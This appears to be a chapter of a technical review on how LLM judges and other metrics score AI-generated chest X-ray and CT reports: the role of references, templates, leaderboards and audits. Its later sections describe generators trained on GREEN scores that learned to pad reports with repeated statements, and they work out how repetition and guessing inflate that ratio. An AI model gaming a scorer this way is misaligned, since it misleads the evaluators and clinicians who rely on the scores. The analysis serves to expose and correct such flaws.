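Inserting an error into a report establishes what changed, but not how clinically significant the change is. In the CT benchmark from *RadMatch*, the radiologists logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the language model had planned and rated only 29% of those significant. They recorded roughly one significant error for every four or five that the team had planned. Radiologists might rate inserted errors in chest X-ray reports differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any test in which only the model's instructions determine the label.

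ReEvalMed's labels are less likely to be wrong because clinicians checked them. But the clinicians checked report pairs that were already labeled, and agreeing with a label is easier than choosing one independently.

Inserted errors are also simpler than real ones. Most tests change only one thing in a report, whereas the drafts in RadEvalExpert have more than four errors on average and share little wording with the reference. With real drafts, a judge must first match the statements in the two reports, a step that altered reports largely remove. High scores on altered reports are therefore best seen as a minimum requirement. A judge that misses a reversed negation in an otherwise identical report will also miss one in a real draft, but it may still fail on real drafts even if it passes these tests.

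Finally, language models wrote most of the errors. They tend to produce the mistakes that their instructions describe, and those instructions mostly follow the same error categories as the judges' prompts, so an error that nobody thought to list will be missing from both. The RadMatch team avoided part of this problem. It used the inserted errors only to vary the quality of the reports, and it took the radiologists' annotations, which included unplanned errors, as the correct answer.

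## How the reference report affects the score

In a test with altered reports, the reference is correct by design because the candidate is a copy of it with errors added. In ordinary use, somebody has to decide which part of the radiologist's report the judge sees and how to treat statements the generator could not have produced. The radiologist may also have missed something. Any of these can change the score even if the candidate and the judge stay the same.

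### Findings or impression

Suppose the findings section of a report reads, "Right lower lobe opacity. Heart size normal. No pleural effusion", and the impression reads, "Right lower lobe pneumonia." A candidate that copies the findings section word for word gets a perfect score from any judge that uses that section as the reference.

If the reference contains only the impression, RadFact's F1 falls to 0. An opacity isn't necessarily pneumonia, so the candidate doesn't entail the reference's only statement. CRIMSON would probably match the opacity with the pneumonia and treat the vaguer wording as underinterpretation. If it rated that error significant, its score would be 0.50.

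If the reference is the whole report, a generator that writes only findings could still be penalized for leaving out the diagnosis. RadMatch's extraction prompt, for example, tells the model to include statements that appear only in the impression. The RadMatch paper scored report generators against the findings section only.

Judges also seem to agree less with radiologists on impressions than on findings. In RadEvalExpert, *RadMatch* reports that Kendall's tau with radiologists' significant errors falls from 0.49 on findings to 0.46 on impressions for its own judge, and from 0.35 to 0.26 for RadFact. GREEN's tau falls more than either. There are only 60 impression studies, so the smaller differences may be chance.

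### Earlier examinations

Radiologists usually compare a new X-ray with the previous one, but many generators receive only the new one. If the reference reads "pulmonary edema has markedly improved", such a generator can report the edema but not the improvement. One of the prompts in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* gives a similar reference sentence as an example of an omitted comparison, which the judge should count as an error.

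RadMatch is more lenient. If only one report mentions that a finding is stable or improving, RadMatch's judge treats the difference as minor and doesn't count it, whereas GREEN's prompt has no such rule. But if the reference describes an effusion as growing and the candidate leaves this out, RadMatch's judge can still grade the omission as major. On CT reports, removing all errors of this kind lowered the error count by at most 0.11 per report, about 2%, so the unfairness is small.

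The reverse case, in which the judge credits a comparison that the generator had no earlier study to support, is worse. A generator that writes "unchanged" out of habit will often match the reference, because many references contain the same word, and a judge that sees only the text will give it credit. Radiologists who know what the generator received can treat the same sentence as a fabrication. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an emergency-department study, tested five models on a single frontal image and defined a hallucination as content that one frontal X-ray can't support. The readers found a hallucination in 17.4% of their ratings of MAIRA-2's reports. References to earlier studies were one of the main examples.

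The reference should therefore match the generator's input. If the generator gets the earlier image, comparisons with it belong in the reference. If it doesn't, developers can remove the comparisons, as *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* did with content that can't come from the image, or at least report comparison errors separately.

### Normal findings

Unlike RadMatch, CRIMSON excludes normal findings. Baharoon and colleagues left them out partly because radiologists differ in which ones they list, as they do with benign findings. Crediting normal statements can also inflate the score of a report that misses the one abnormality that matters.

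RadMatch objects that some normal statements answer the doctor's question. Suppose a doctor has just inserted a central line and the reference reads, "Right jugular line in good position. No pneumothorax." If a candidate reports only the line, CRIMSON ignores the missing sentence and gives it 1.0. RadMatch counts a critical omission if it is given the indication, because the doctor can't tell whether the generator looked for a pneumothorax.

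CRIMSON's formula gives a blank report a perfect score if the patient is healthy. This is more reasonable in the workflow that Baharoon and colleagues have in mind, where the radiologist starts from a normal template that already contains "no pneumothorax". It is a problem if the draft goes to a clinician unedited.

The effect on a whole dataset can be large. In IU-Xray, where most studies are normal, about half of the significant reference findings are pertinent negatives under RadMatch's tiers. An empty report has 0.65 significant errors per study and a normal template has 0.38, but CRIMSON can't distinguish the empty report from the template.

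The evidence that extra normal findings inflate scores is mixed. When the RadMatch team added five generic normal sentences to every ReXVal candidate, GREEN's average score fell by 0.06. Its tau with radiologists also fell, from 0.62 to 0.54, so the extra sentences did disturb its ranking. RadMatch's tau barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79. Ranking negative findings by the clinical question therefore seems to avoid most of the noise that worried CRIMSON's developers, but it requires an indication, which some datasets don't include.

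### Whether silence means absence

If the reference doesn't mention the pleura, there may have been no effusion, or the radiologist may not have thought a small one worth recording. A judge has to pick an interpretation. RadMatch assumes that an abnormality missing from the reference was absent, so it counts an abnormality that appears only in the candidate as an error, but it doesn't penalize a normal statement that appears only in the candidate. RadFact counts both as unsupported, so a candidate that adds a correct "no pleural effusion" loses precision.

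RadMatch doesn't penalise a candidate for adding a side or size to a finding, for example if the reference reads "pleural effusion" and the candidate reads "left pleural effusion". In some RadJudge cases from the CRIMSON paper, the reference also leaves out a location or a benign finding expected at the patient's age. Both teams accept that a reference can be less detailed than a good candidate, but neither judge can recognise a serious finding that the radiologist overlooked.

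### Reporting style across hospitals

Hospitals differ in how much their radiologists leave unsaid and in how they word their reports. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether this affects scores. The team collected 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then inserted a few errors to make a candidate. The team scored each candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten report without the inserted errors. A metric that ignores style should give the same score both times.

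Six of the seven metrics, including BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and two versions of RadCliQ, gave significantly better scores against the rewritten reference at every hospital. The exception was a version of FineRadScore, the only metric built on a large language model. Its score is the number of lines that GPT-4 identifies as needing correction.

The test is hard on the older metrics because GPT-4 was told to leave the other lines unchanged when it inserted the errors. The candidate and the rewritten reference therefore share most of their wording, not just a similar style. The GPT-4 judge did not clearly pass the test either. Its differences were not significant at any one hospital, but they favoured the rewritten reference at all six. If style had no effect, all six differences would go in the same direction only about one time in 32.

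The style of the references also affected the ranking. An internal medicine physician and a radiology resident counted the errors, and the GPT-4 judge's Spearman correlation with their counts (a rank correlation that, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1) ranged across hospitals from 0.34 to 0.60 with the original references and from 0.52 to 0.78 with the rewritten ones. The biggest gain, from 0.34 to 0.69, was for the German reports, which had been machine-translated and contained phrases such as "gastric tube subphrenically blanked out". Banerjee and colleagues write that the correlation rose at every site, but their table shows a fall for Saudi Arabia, from 0.60 to 0.52. With either kind of reference, every other metric had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals.

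Rewriting references into a common style therefore looks useful when the originals are badly translated or full of local abbreviations. But rewriting can also introduce errors, and a clinician checked only 10 of the 240 rewritten reports for changes in content.

The RadMatch team's CT benchmark later tested much the same thing. Its candidates are reference reports rewritten in one of about ten reporting styles, most with added errors. The change of style barely affected the radiologists, who logged three errors, none of them significant, in 32 readings of candidates with no planned errors. BLEU's tau with the radiologists' total errors was 0.02, compared with 0.53 for RadMatch, 0.44 for CRIMSON and 0.16 for GREEN. Some of GREEN's weakness may come from its training on chest X-ray reports rather than from the change of style.

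### Radiologists who read the image

The radiologists who graded ReXVal, RadEvalExpert and RadPref compared each candidate with the reference text, so any mistake in the reference affects their error counts. A judge can repeat that mistake and still agree perfectly with the radiologists. Someone has to look at the X-ray to find such mistakes.

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, MedGemma wrote ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. Two radiologists assessed the reports against the images, using the 12 areas and the relevance label described earlier. A report was *admissible* if it got every relevant area right. Only 39.4% of the generated reports were admissible, but 30 of the 97 original findings sections (30.9%) also failed this standard.

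The paper then compared the ratings with 14 automatic metric variants, all using the original findings section as the reference. It averaged each metric over the ten reports for each X-ray study and calculated Spearman's correlation between these averages and the share of each study's reports that were admissible.

| Metric | Correlation with radiologists | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
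| GREEN (distilled) | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ, version 1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadCliQ, version 0 | 0.476 | 0.288 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| FORTE (clinical keywords), all groups | 0.432 | 0.247 to 0.586 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert embedding similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| FORTE, degree | 0.383 | 0.208 to 0.536 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
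| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| FORTE, impression | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.445 |
| FORTE, feature | 0.229 | 0.026 to 0.399 |
| FORTE, landmark | 0.135 | −0.068 to 0.310 |
| CheXbert F1, positive findings | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

GREEN's lead is large, and it is encouraging that a judge that sees only text does this well when almost a third of the references are flawed. But because the study averaged over ten reports for each X-ray, the correlation shows whether a judge can tell which X-rays MedGemma described badly, not whether it can pick the best of the ten drafts. The radiologists could also see the original findings while rating, which may have biased their ratings towards the same text that GREEN used. The study didn't include CRIMSON, RadFact or RadMatch.

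Lim and colleagues instead hid the source of each report. Three thoracic radiologists looked at the X-rays of 478 emergency patients and rated six reports for each patient, one from the hospital and five from the models. The main scale was RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review score, whose worst grade is an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. The figures are percentages of the readers' ratings.

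| Source of the report | Unacceptable significant miss | Any significant miss | Usable with at most minor edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% |

About one rating in seven put the human report in the worst category. The hospital's circumstances were unusual. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when a national strike by junior doctors left the emergency work to overstretched senior radiologists. The hospital's reports are also very short, with a median of five words, compared with 275 for MedGemma's, so blinding can't have been complete. AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, is listed among the paper's affiliations, so AIRead's lead needs confirmation elsewhere.

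All the patients also had a same-day CT scan, which shows much more than an X-ray. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned 87 of the 202 pleural effusions seen on CT (43.1%), 156 of the 257 lung opacities (60.7%) and 23 of the 112 nodules or masses (20.5%). An X-ray can't show all of these, but AIRead reported 138 of the 202 effusions from the same images, with 22 false alarms among the 276 patients without one, so many of the effusions the radiologists left out were visible.

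### What a wrong reference does to the score

AIRead correctly reported 138 effusions and the hospital radiologists' reports contained 87 correct ones, so at least 51 of AIRead's correct effusions were missing from those reports. If the reports had served as references, a judge that treats unmentioned findings as absent would have marked those 51 as false. AIRead reported only 22 false effusions, so at least 51 of every 73 flags, or 70%, would have penalized a correct statement. The study used a program to extract the findings from the reports, so the exact numbers may be slightly off.

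An error in the reference can reverse the ranking of candidate reports for a single patient. If the reference describes a normal chest but the patient has a moderate effusion, CRIMSON gives −0.33 to a candidate that reports the effusion and 1.0 to one that misses it. RadMatch counts one significant error for the correct candidate and none for the wrong one.

Across many reports, the damage depends on whether the generator and the reference make the same mistakes. Take a single finding that is either present or absent. Suppose the reference is wrong about it with probability r and the generator with probability g, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

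disagreement = r(1 − g) + g(1 − r) = r + (1 − 2r)g

If the reference is wrong 10% of the time (r = 0.10), a perfect generator disagrees with it 10% of the time, and a generator that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with it 18% of the time. The perfect generator still scores better, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, and nobody can tell from its score that it is perfect.

The independence assumption is the weak point because generators learn from reports like the references, so they can learn to leave out what radiologists habitually leave out. A generator that matched the reference, mistakes included, would have no disagreements with it and would score better than one that made no mistakes. Reference errors matter more as generators approach the accuracy of the radiologists who wrote the references, because those errors cause a growing share of the remaining disagreements.

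### Checking a report from its text alone

One way to avoid the effect of a bad reference is to use no reference. The simplest version gives a language model only the candidate report and asks whether the report contains an error. Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how well this works.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of 1,024 copies of CT, MRI and X-ray reports. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. On the X-ray reports, half of which were of the chest, GPT-4.1 detected 85.4% of inappropriate recommendations and 79.2% of errors in anatomical location, but only 47.9% of physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications". Every report in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often the models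 would flag a correct report.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital. Two senior radiologists had found an error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3 caught 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were right. On 300 reports with errors, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. It also did reasonably well at another hospital, where its sensitivity and specificity averaged 0.94.

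The studies disagree mostly because they looked for different errors. Wang and colleagues counted only mistakes that a reader can find in the text, such as an impression that contradicts the findings, a side that changes partway through the report or a misnumbered list. They explicitly excluded findings that are visible on the image but absent from the report. Some of the errors in the other study can't be detected from the text alone. For example, if an error changes a lesion's location from the right to the left frontal lobe and the report mentions the lesion only once, nothing in the text contradicts the new side. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 are also older models, and they received a plain prompt without examples.

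That doesn't explain everything, because an impossible phrase is plainly visible in the text. In the Qwen3 study, accuracy was 0.96 on the 10,000 reports the team used to choose a model, and it is hard to see why it rose to 0.99 on the full set. A checker that never flagged anything would get about 0.95 on the 10,000 reports if errors were as rare there as in the full set.

False alarms are the other difficulty, since real reports contain few errors of this kind. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) confirmed only 14 in its sample from MIMIC-III, an older hospital dataset, and two each in its samples from CheXpert and Open-i. Its simplest version flagged mismatches between a report's header and its text, such as different dates. Another version still raised many false alarms because it compared sentences word by word, so the team added a pass to recheck each suspected contradiction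 against the whole report.

Even a perfect text checker couldn't replace a judge, because a real report about another patient, like the candidates in ReXVal, can be fluent and consistent but wrong about nearly everything. A template report of a normal X-ray would also pass the checker.

### Judges that see the X-ray

A judge that sees the image can in principle catch these cases. It can also notice a finding that both the candidate and the reference leave out, which comparing the two texts can't reveal. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a model on pairs of true and altered findings with their locations to check each statement in a report against the X-ray. The model's results had a concordance of 0.997 with a check against ground truth. But it checks only what the report states, so it can't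 detect omissions.

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that covers both. It uses a list of 69 possible findings and works in three steps.

1. MedGemma-27B looks at the X-ray and answers two opposite questions about each finding: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. The average of the two answers gives a belief I between 0 and 1. A model that tends to say yes to everything ends up near 0.5, which means "don't know". Another model writes five free descriptions of the image, and a finding that keeps turning up in them can raise the belief.
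2. GPT-4o-mini reads the candidate report and marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned.
3. An asserted finding scores I − 0.75, a denied one 0.25 − I and an unmentioned one 0.

If the belief in an effusion is 0.9, a report that mentions it gains 0.15, a report that denies it loses 0.65, and a report that doesn't address it is not directly penalized. The judge then weights each finding by the model's confidence and by its relevance to the indication, and divides the total by the highest total possible for that X-ray. Omissions therefore lower the score through lost credit, much as they do in CRIMSON.

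The team tested RadRef on ReXVal by comparing pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray. The table shows how often each judge ranked a pair in the same order as the radiologists, excluding pairs that the judge scored equally.

| Judge | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadRef (no reference) | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
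| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |

RadRef comes close to judges that had the reference, even though the radiologists' counts came from that same reference, which favours those judges. But it gave equal scores to 38% of the pairs. With ties counted as half right, its agreement is 64.3%, and its tau-b of 0.353 is below GREEN's (0.399) and CRIMSON's (0.480). On 100 further studies with reports from a generator and from radiologists, its tau-b for omissions was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists who read them. That is a good result for a judge without a reference, though the agreement between the radiologists is low.

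The main risk is that the judge's reading of the X-ray replaces the radiologist's, and it may be worse. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that five of six vision-language models invented abnormalities on normal chest X-rays with near-perfect confidence, and that the models reported common findings too often and rare ones too seldom. In the emergency-department study, the MedGemma reports described a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none. RadRef questions its model more carefully than that study did, but uses a model from the same family.

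A judge that receives an image may ignore it. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) therefore requires tests in which neither the text nor the image is enough on its own to find the error. Schwartz and colleagues changed the X-ray, the report and the indication in turn and confirmed that RadRef's score depends on each. This rules out a judge that only reads the text, but the judge and the report generator can still make the same mistake. If MedGemma both writes the draft and supplies the beliefs, an opacity that it wrongly detects both times earns credit.

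## Judges applied to real model output: audits, rankings and training

Developers run judges on real drafts to find a generator's errors, to rank it against other generators and to train it. A ranking can still be right if the judge's mistakes cancel out over thousands of reports, but a developer who reads the error list needs each decision to be right. Training is the hardest case because it reinforces any output that the judge mistakenly scores too high, so a rare flaw in the judge can become a common flaw in the reports.

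### Radiologists review single decisions

RadMatch stores every match and verdict, so radiologists can check them one at a time. In the *RadMatch* audit, three radiologists reviewed 20 studies each. They saw the reference report, the draft and the judge's decisions, and confirmed or corrected each decision with a reason. The drafts came from 13 report generators and six normal templates. Of the 60 studies, 48 were CT scans and only 12 were chest X-rays, which supplied 97 of the 1,091 decisions.

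| Decision by the judge | Confirmed, all 60 studies | Confirmed, 12 chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Two findings match, or a finding has no match | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| No error | 99.4% | 100% |
| An error, whatever its significance | 93.6% | 90.6% |
| Insignificant error | 86.2% | 76.2% |
| Significant error | 75 of 100 | 9 of 11 |

The judge is much better at finding differences than at deciding which matter. The radiologists rejected 25 of its 100 "significant" calls, downgrading 21 to insignificant and removing four. They also upgraded ten insignificant errors to significant and added three significant errors that the judge had missed, for a total of 88 significant errors. The judge was therefore right in 75% of its significant calls, and it labelled as significant 85% of the errors that the radiologists considered significant.

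The two totals, 100 and 88, agree more closely than the individual decisions do because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The judge's count was within one error of the corrected count in 88% of studies. This is good enough for comparing averages, but a developer reading the list can expect about one in four errors marked significant to be overrated.

The chest X-ray samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Nine out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 95%. Each X-ray study involved about eight decisions, so even with a 97.8% match rate, about one report in six would contain a wrong match if the mistakes were independent.

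The audit probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the radiologists saw its answers first. Agreeing with a visible answer is easier than noticing an error the judge overlooked, so the judge may well have missed more than three errors. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, and two readers often disagreed about significance in the team's CT benchmark, so a second reader might have rejected different calls from the 25 rejected here.

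The team also examined the 20 ReXVal reports on which RadMatch, using Claude Opus 5.5, differed most from the radiologists' average. It overcounted in 11 of them, mostly because it graded a small difference as major (five reports) or split one clinical judgment into several findings (four). It undercounted in the other nine, mostly because it graded a significant difference as minor (four) or accepted a match too easily (three). These causes are the judgment of another language model, Gemma 4 31B, which chose them from a fixed list.

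A stored record also lets a radiologist overrule the reference. In one chest CT study, the generator described a catheter running into the stomach of an intubated patient. The reference didn't mention a catheter, so the judge counted it as a significant error. A radiologist who thinks the catheter was there can find that entry and discount it, which an overall score wouldn't allow.

### Severity labels and pooled votes

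Baharoon and colleagues found that CRIMSON's severity levels agreed with the radiologists' 75% to 82% of the time, but this counts only errors that both had found. If a radiologist lists ten errors and the judge finds six of them, giving five the same severity, the agreement is 5/6, or 83%, even though the judge found and correctly labelled only half of the radiologist's errors. The errors that only one side found are probably also harder to label.

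The team also used GPT-5's labels on 140,000 report pairs to train MedGemma, a model that hospitals can run locally, to imitate the judge. The trained model agreed with the radiologists in 74% to 80% of cases, one to four percentage points less than GPT-5.2. This makes it a reasonable substitute for labelling severity, subject to the same limit on which errors count.

*RadJEPA* compares marks for whole reports rather than single decisions. Two human annotators and three small models (MedGemma-4B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-4B) marked 500 reports from 0 to 5. One generator wrote all the reports. Half came from MIMIC-CXR and half from IU-Xray. The team pooled the models' marks by majority vote and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one.

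| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Annotator 1 with annotator 2 | 0.91 |
| Pooled vote with annotator 1 | 0.88 |
| Pooled vote with annotator 2 | 0.81 |
| Single models with annotator 1 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Single models with annotator 2 | 0.75 to 0.80 |

Pooling helped slightly, and the vote agreed with the humans almost as closely as they agreed with each other. But the paper calls them only "clinical annotators" and doesn't give their qualifications, although its conclusion refers to a "radiologist study", so the result can't show that the vote agrees with radiologists.

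The paper also reports that 94% of the pooled marks were within one point of the human marks. Agreement this high is easy to reach because most marks were 3, 4 or 5, and a judge that gave every report a 4 would be within one point on all of those.

The team re-read 200 reports from the same sample whose references mentioned a pleural effusion or pneumothorax. In 33 of them, the generator using RadJEPA had denied both findings even though one was present. With RAD-DINO, the rival image encoder, there were 37 such errors. RadJEPA had a slightly higher GREEN score, but its rate of these potentially dangerous denials was similar, which an overall score doesn't reveal.

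### The ReXrank leaderboard

Leaderboards use judges to compare generators from different teams. In November 2024, *ReXrank* covered 16 models from 10 institutions. It tested them on MIMIC-CXR, IU-Xray, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. The private set is useful because developers can't train on it, and many of the models had trained on MIMIC-CXR or one of the other public datasets.

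The leaderboard calculates eight metrics, including GREEN and FineRadScore, but its default ranking uses RadCliQ and so does not depend on a language-model judge.

Lower RadCliQ scores are better, so ReXrank takes the reciprocal of each model's average score on each dataset and averages the four results. This favours models that do very well on one dataset. If model A has RadCliQ scores of 0.8 and 1.2 on two datasets, the reciprocals are 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04. Model B, with 1.0 on both, gets 1.00 and ranks lower, although the two models have the same average RadCliQ.

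The four datasets also count equally, so the 200 CheXpert Plus studies have the same total weight as the 10,000 in ReXGradient. MedVersa, one of the leading models, scored 0.98 on ReXGradient and 0.92 on MIMIC-CXR but only 0.72 on CheXpert Plus, where it came fourth. Because CheXpert Plus has so few studies, MedVersa's score there had a margin of error of 0.10, five times as large as on MIMIC-CXR.

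### Comparing generators with a normal template

The best generator on a leaderboard may still be of no use to a radiologist. To check this, the RadMatch paper scored ten chest X-ray models and a normal template on ReXrank's test sets, leaving out the CheXpert Plus studies without a findings section. The template for each dataset was the most common findings text among the normal reports in its training data.

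The table shows the average number of significant errors per report on the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies for some of the models. Missed findings include those that the draft contradicts, and unsupported findings include some that the draft misstates. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Report | Missed | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
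| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
| EVLF-FM | 2.13 | 0.56 | 2.69 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 0.00 | 2.86 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

Only three of the ten models had significantly fewer errors than the template, a text not written for the individual patient. The same three beat it on the 62 CheXpert Plus studies, and none did on IU-Xray, so 6 of the 30 runs beat the template. On CT, only 2 of 41 runs did.

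MAIRA-2 makes far fewer significant errors per report on IU-Xray (0.37) than on MIMIC-CXR (2.28), but this is mostly because IU-Xray has more healthy patients. The template makes only 0.38 errors per report on IU-Xray, almost the same as MAIRA-2, while on MIMIC-CXR MAIRA-2 makes 0.25 fewer than the template.

To beat the template, a generator must recover more findings than it invents. Compared with the template, MedGemma 1.5 4B misses 0.70 fewer significant findings per report but adds 0.79 more unsupported ones. It has clearly learned something from the images, but a radiologist would have slightly more to correct. EVLF-FM has nearly the same total number of errors, but it writes only one or two sentences, so it invents fewer findings and misses more.

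These totals treat a missed finding and an unsupported one as equally bad. If an unsupported finding counted w times as much as a missed one, a model would tie with the template when:

w = (template's missed − model's missed) / (model's unsupported − template's unsupported)

For CheXagent-2 this gives (2.48 − 1.45) / (0.63 − 0.05) ≈ 1.8, so a hospital that considered a false finding twice as harmful as an omission would be better off with the template than with the best model. For MedGemma 1.5 4B, w is about 0.9, so it would beat the template if the hospital considered omissions a little worse than false findings.

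The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the generators. Some findings that RadMatch counts as unsupported will be real findings that the radiologist left out. MedGemma 1.5 4B would tie with the template if about a tenth of its unsupported findings stopped counting as errors. RadMatch also tends to overrate significance. If it does this for added findings, most of which were harmless in the CT benchmark, it penalizes the generators much more than the template, which adds almost nothing.

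On CRIMSON's scale, the template scores 0 on studies with an abnormal finding that carries weight and 1 on the rest, so its average over a dataset equals the share of studies without such a finding. If that share is 60%, the template averages 0.60, and a generator that averages 0.45 scores lower than the template even though its average is positive. Developers who publish average CRIMSON scores should also publish the template's average.

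The template's rank can depend heavily on the metric. On CT-RATE, a chest CT dataset, it ranks first of 12 reporting methods on both GREEN and the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L. It ranks third on RadMatch, and last on CheXbert's F1 because it never reports a disease. A developer who tests only on GREEN could mistake a generator that has learned to write only normal reports for a good one.

The stored findings can also explain why a generator does worse than the template. Merlin, a CT model, averaged 6.50 significant errors per report, compared with 5.34 for the template, but these averages don't identify the cause. In 86% of the abdominal studies whose reference described a prostate, Merlin reported that the uterus had been removed. It was evidently repeating a common phrase regardless of the image.

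### Training a generator on GREEN scores

A judge that can compare two drafts can also supply training data. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *CheXalign* to improve CheXagent and its smaller successor, CheXagent-2, without asking radiologists for ratings.

1. The generator wrote four reports for each X-ray in its MIMIC-CXR training set, which had 80,000 examples for CheXagent and 148,000 for CheXagent-2.
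2. A judge, either GREEN or BERTScore, compared each report with the radiologist's reference.
3. The highest-scoring report became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer.
4. A preference-training method, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), made the generator more likely to write reports like the preferred ones.

When the team used GREEN to choose both the training pairs and the training settings, DPO made CheXagent's reports on the validation set 2.5 times as long, increasing the average from 55.8 to 140.2 words. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, exactly or in other words. The other four methods increased the length by 13% to 100%.

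The preferred reports in the training data were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, so training greatly amplified a small bias. Part of the problem lay in choosing the settings. The team kept the same training pairs but chose the settings with a length-controlled score:

LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(candidate length / reference length, 1)

The DPO reports then averaged 68.7 words, 1.23 times the original length. Another method, KTO, which learns from single reports marked good or bad instead of pairs, left the length unchanged.

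The length correction penalizes good drafts when references are short. If a reference has five words, the median length in the emergency-department study described earlier, a perfect 20-word draft can't score more than 0.25. LC-GREEN is reasonable for MIMIC-CXR, but at a hospital with such short references, training with it would teach a generator to leave out details.

Longer reports aren't always a sign of gaming the metric. CheXagent-2 averaged 46.8 words per report before DPO with GREEN, fewer than the radiologists, and 60.9 afterward, close to the reference length. Some of the added text may have been findings that it used to omit.

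#### Did the reports get better?

A generator trained on GREEN should score higher on GREEN, so Hein and colleagues also measured CheXbert F1, which neither judge had used in training. The table shows CheXagent's results on the MIMIC-CXR test set with KTO, the best method for both judges. The CheXbert column is the average of four F1 scores.

| Training signal | GREEN | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
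| None | 0.249 | 0.856 | 47.9 |
| GREEN | 0.328 | 0.867 | 51.7 |
| BERTScore | 0.304 | 0.872 | 54.6 |

Training on GREEN raised GREEN by 32% but CheXbert F1 by only 8%. Training on BERTScore, a general-purpose metric that takes little compute, raised GREEN by 22% and CheXbert F1 by 14%, and it gave a better CheXbert result than training on GREEN with all five training methods. The team attributes this to the generator overfitting to GREEN, which fits the signs of repetition. CheXbert ignores the side and size of findings, so the result doesn't prove that training on BERTScore produced safer reports.

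The order was reversed with CheXagent-2. GREEN training raised CheXbert F1 from 55.1 to 56.4, while BERTScore training left it nearly unchanged at 55.0, and most of these differences weren't statistically significant. A radiologist also colour-coded the reports for three selected patients. In one, the original CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides, which the GREEN-trained version reported. GREEN seemed the better judge in these cases, but some reports still contained repetitions. Three patients are too few to show whether training on a judge makes reports safer.

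### Why repetition raises a ratio

GREEN's score is M / (M + S), where M is the number of matched findings and S is the number of significant errors. In the first worked example, the score was 1/4 = 0.25. If the draft mentioned the calcified aorta three more times and the judge counted every mention, the score would rise to 4/7 = 0.57, even though the draft would contain no new information and the effusion would still be on the wrong side.

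Guessing can pay too. Suppose a generator adds a statement that has a probability p of matching and otherwise counts as a significant error. The expected score becomes:

(M + p) / (M + S + 1)

Adding a statement raises a draft's expected score whenever p, the statement's chance of matching, is greater than the current score, M / (M + S). CheXagent's average GREEN score before training was 0.249, so a typical draft would gain from any added statement with more than about a one-in-four chance of matching. The incentive to guess weakens as the score rises, but repeating a correct statement raises any score below 1, as long as the judge counts the repetition.

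RadMatch tested this by repeating the whole text of each ReXVal candidate. If GREEN had counted every finding and every error twice, its score would have stayed the same. Instead, it rose by 0.08, which suggests that the judge merged repeated errors more often than repeated matches. RadMatch's own error count rose by only 0.02 and didn't change for 94.5% of the reports, because both copies of a finding match the same reference finding.

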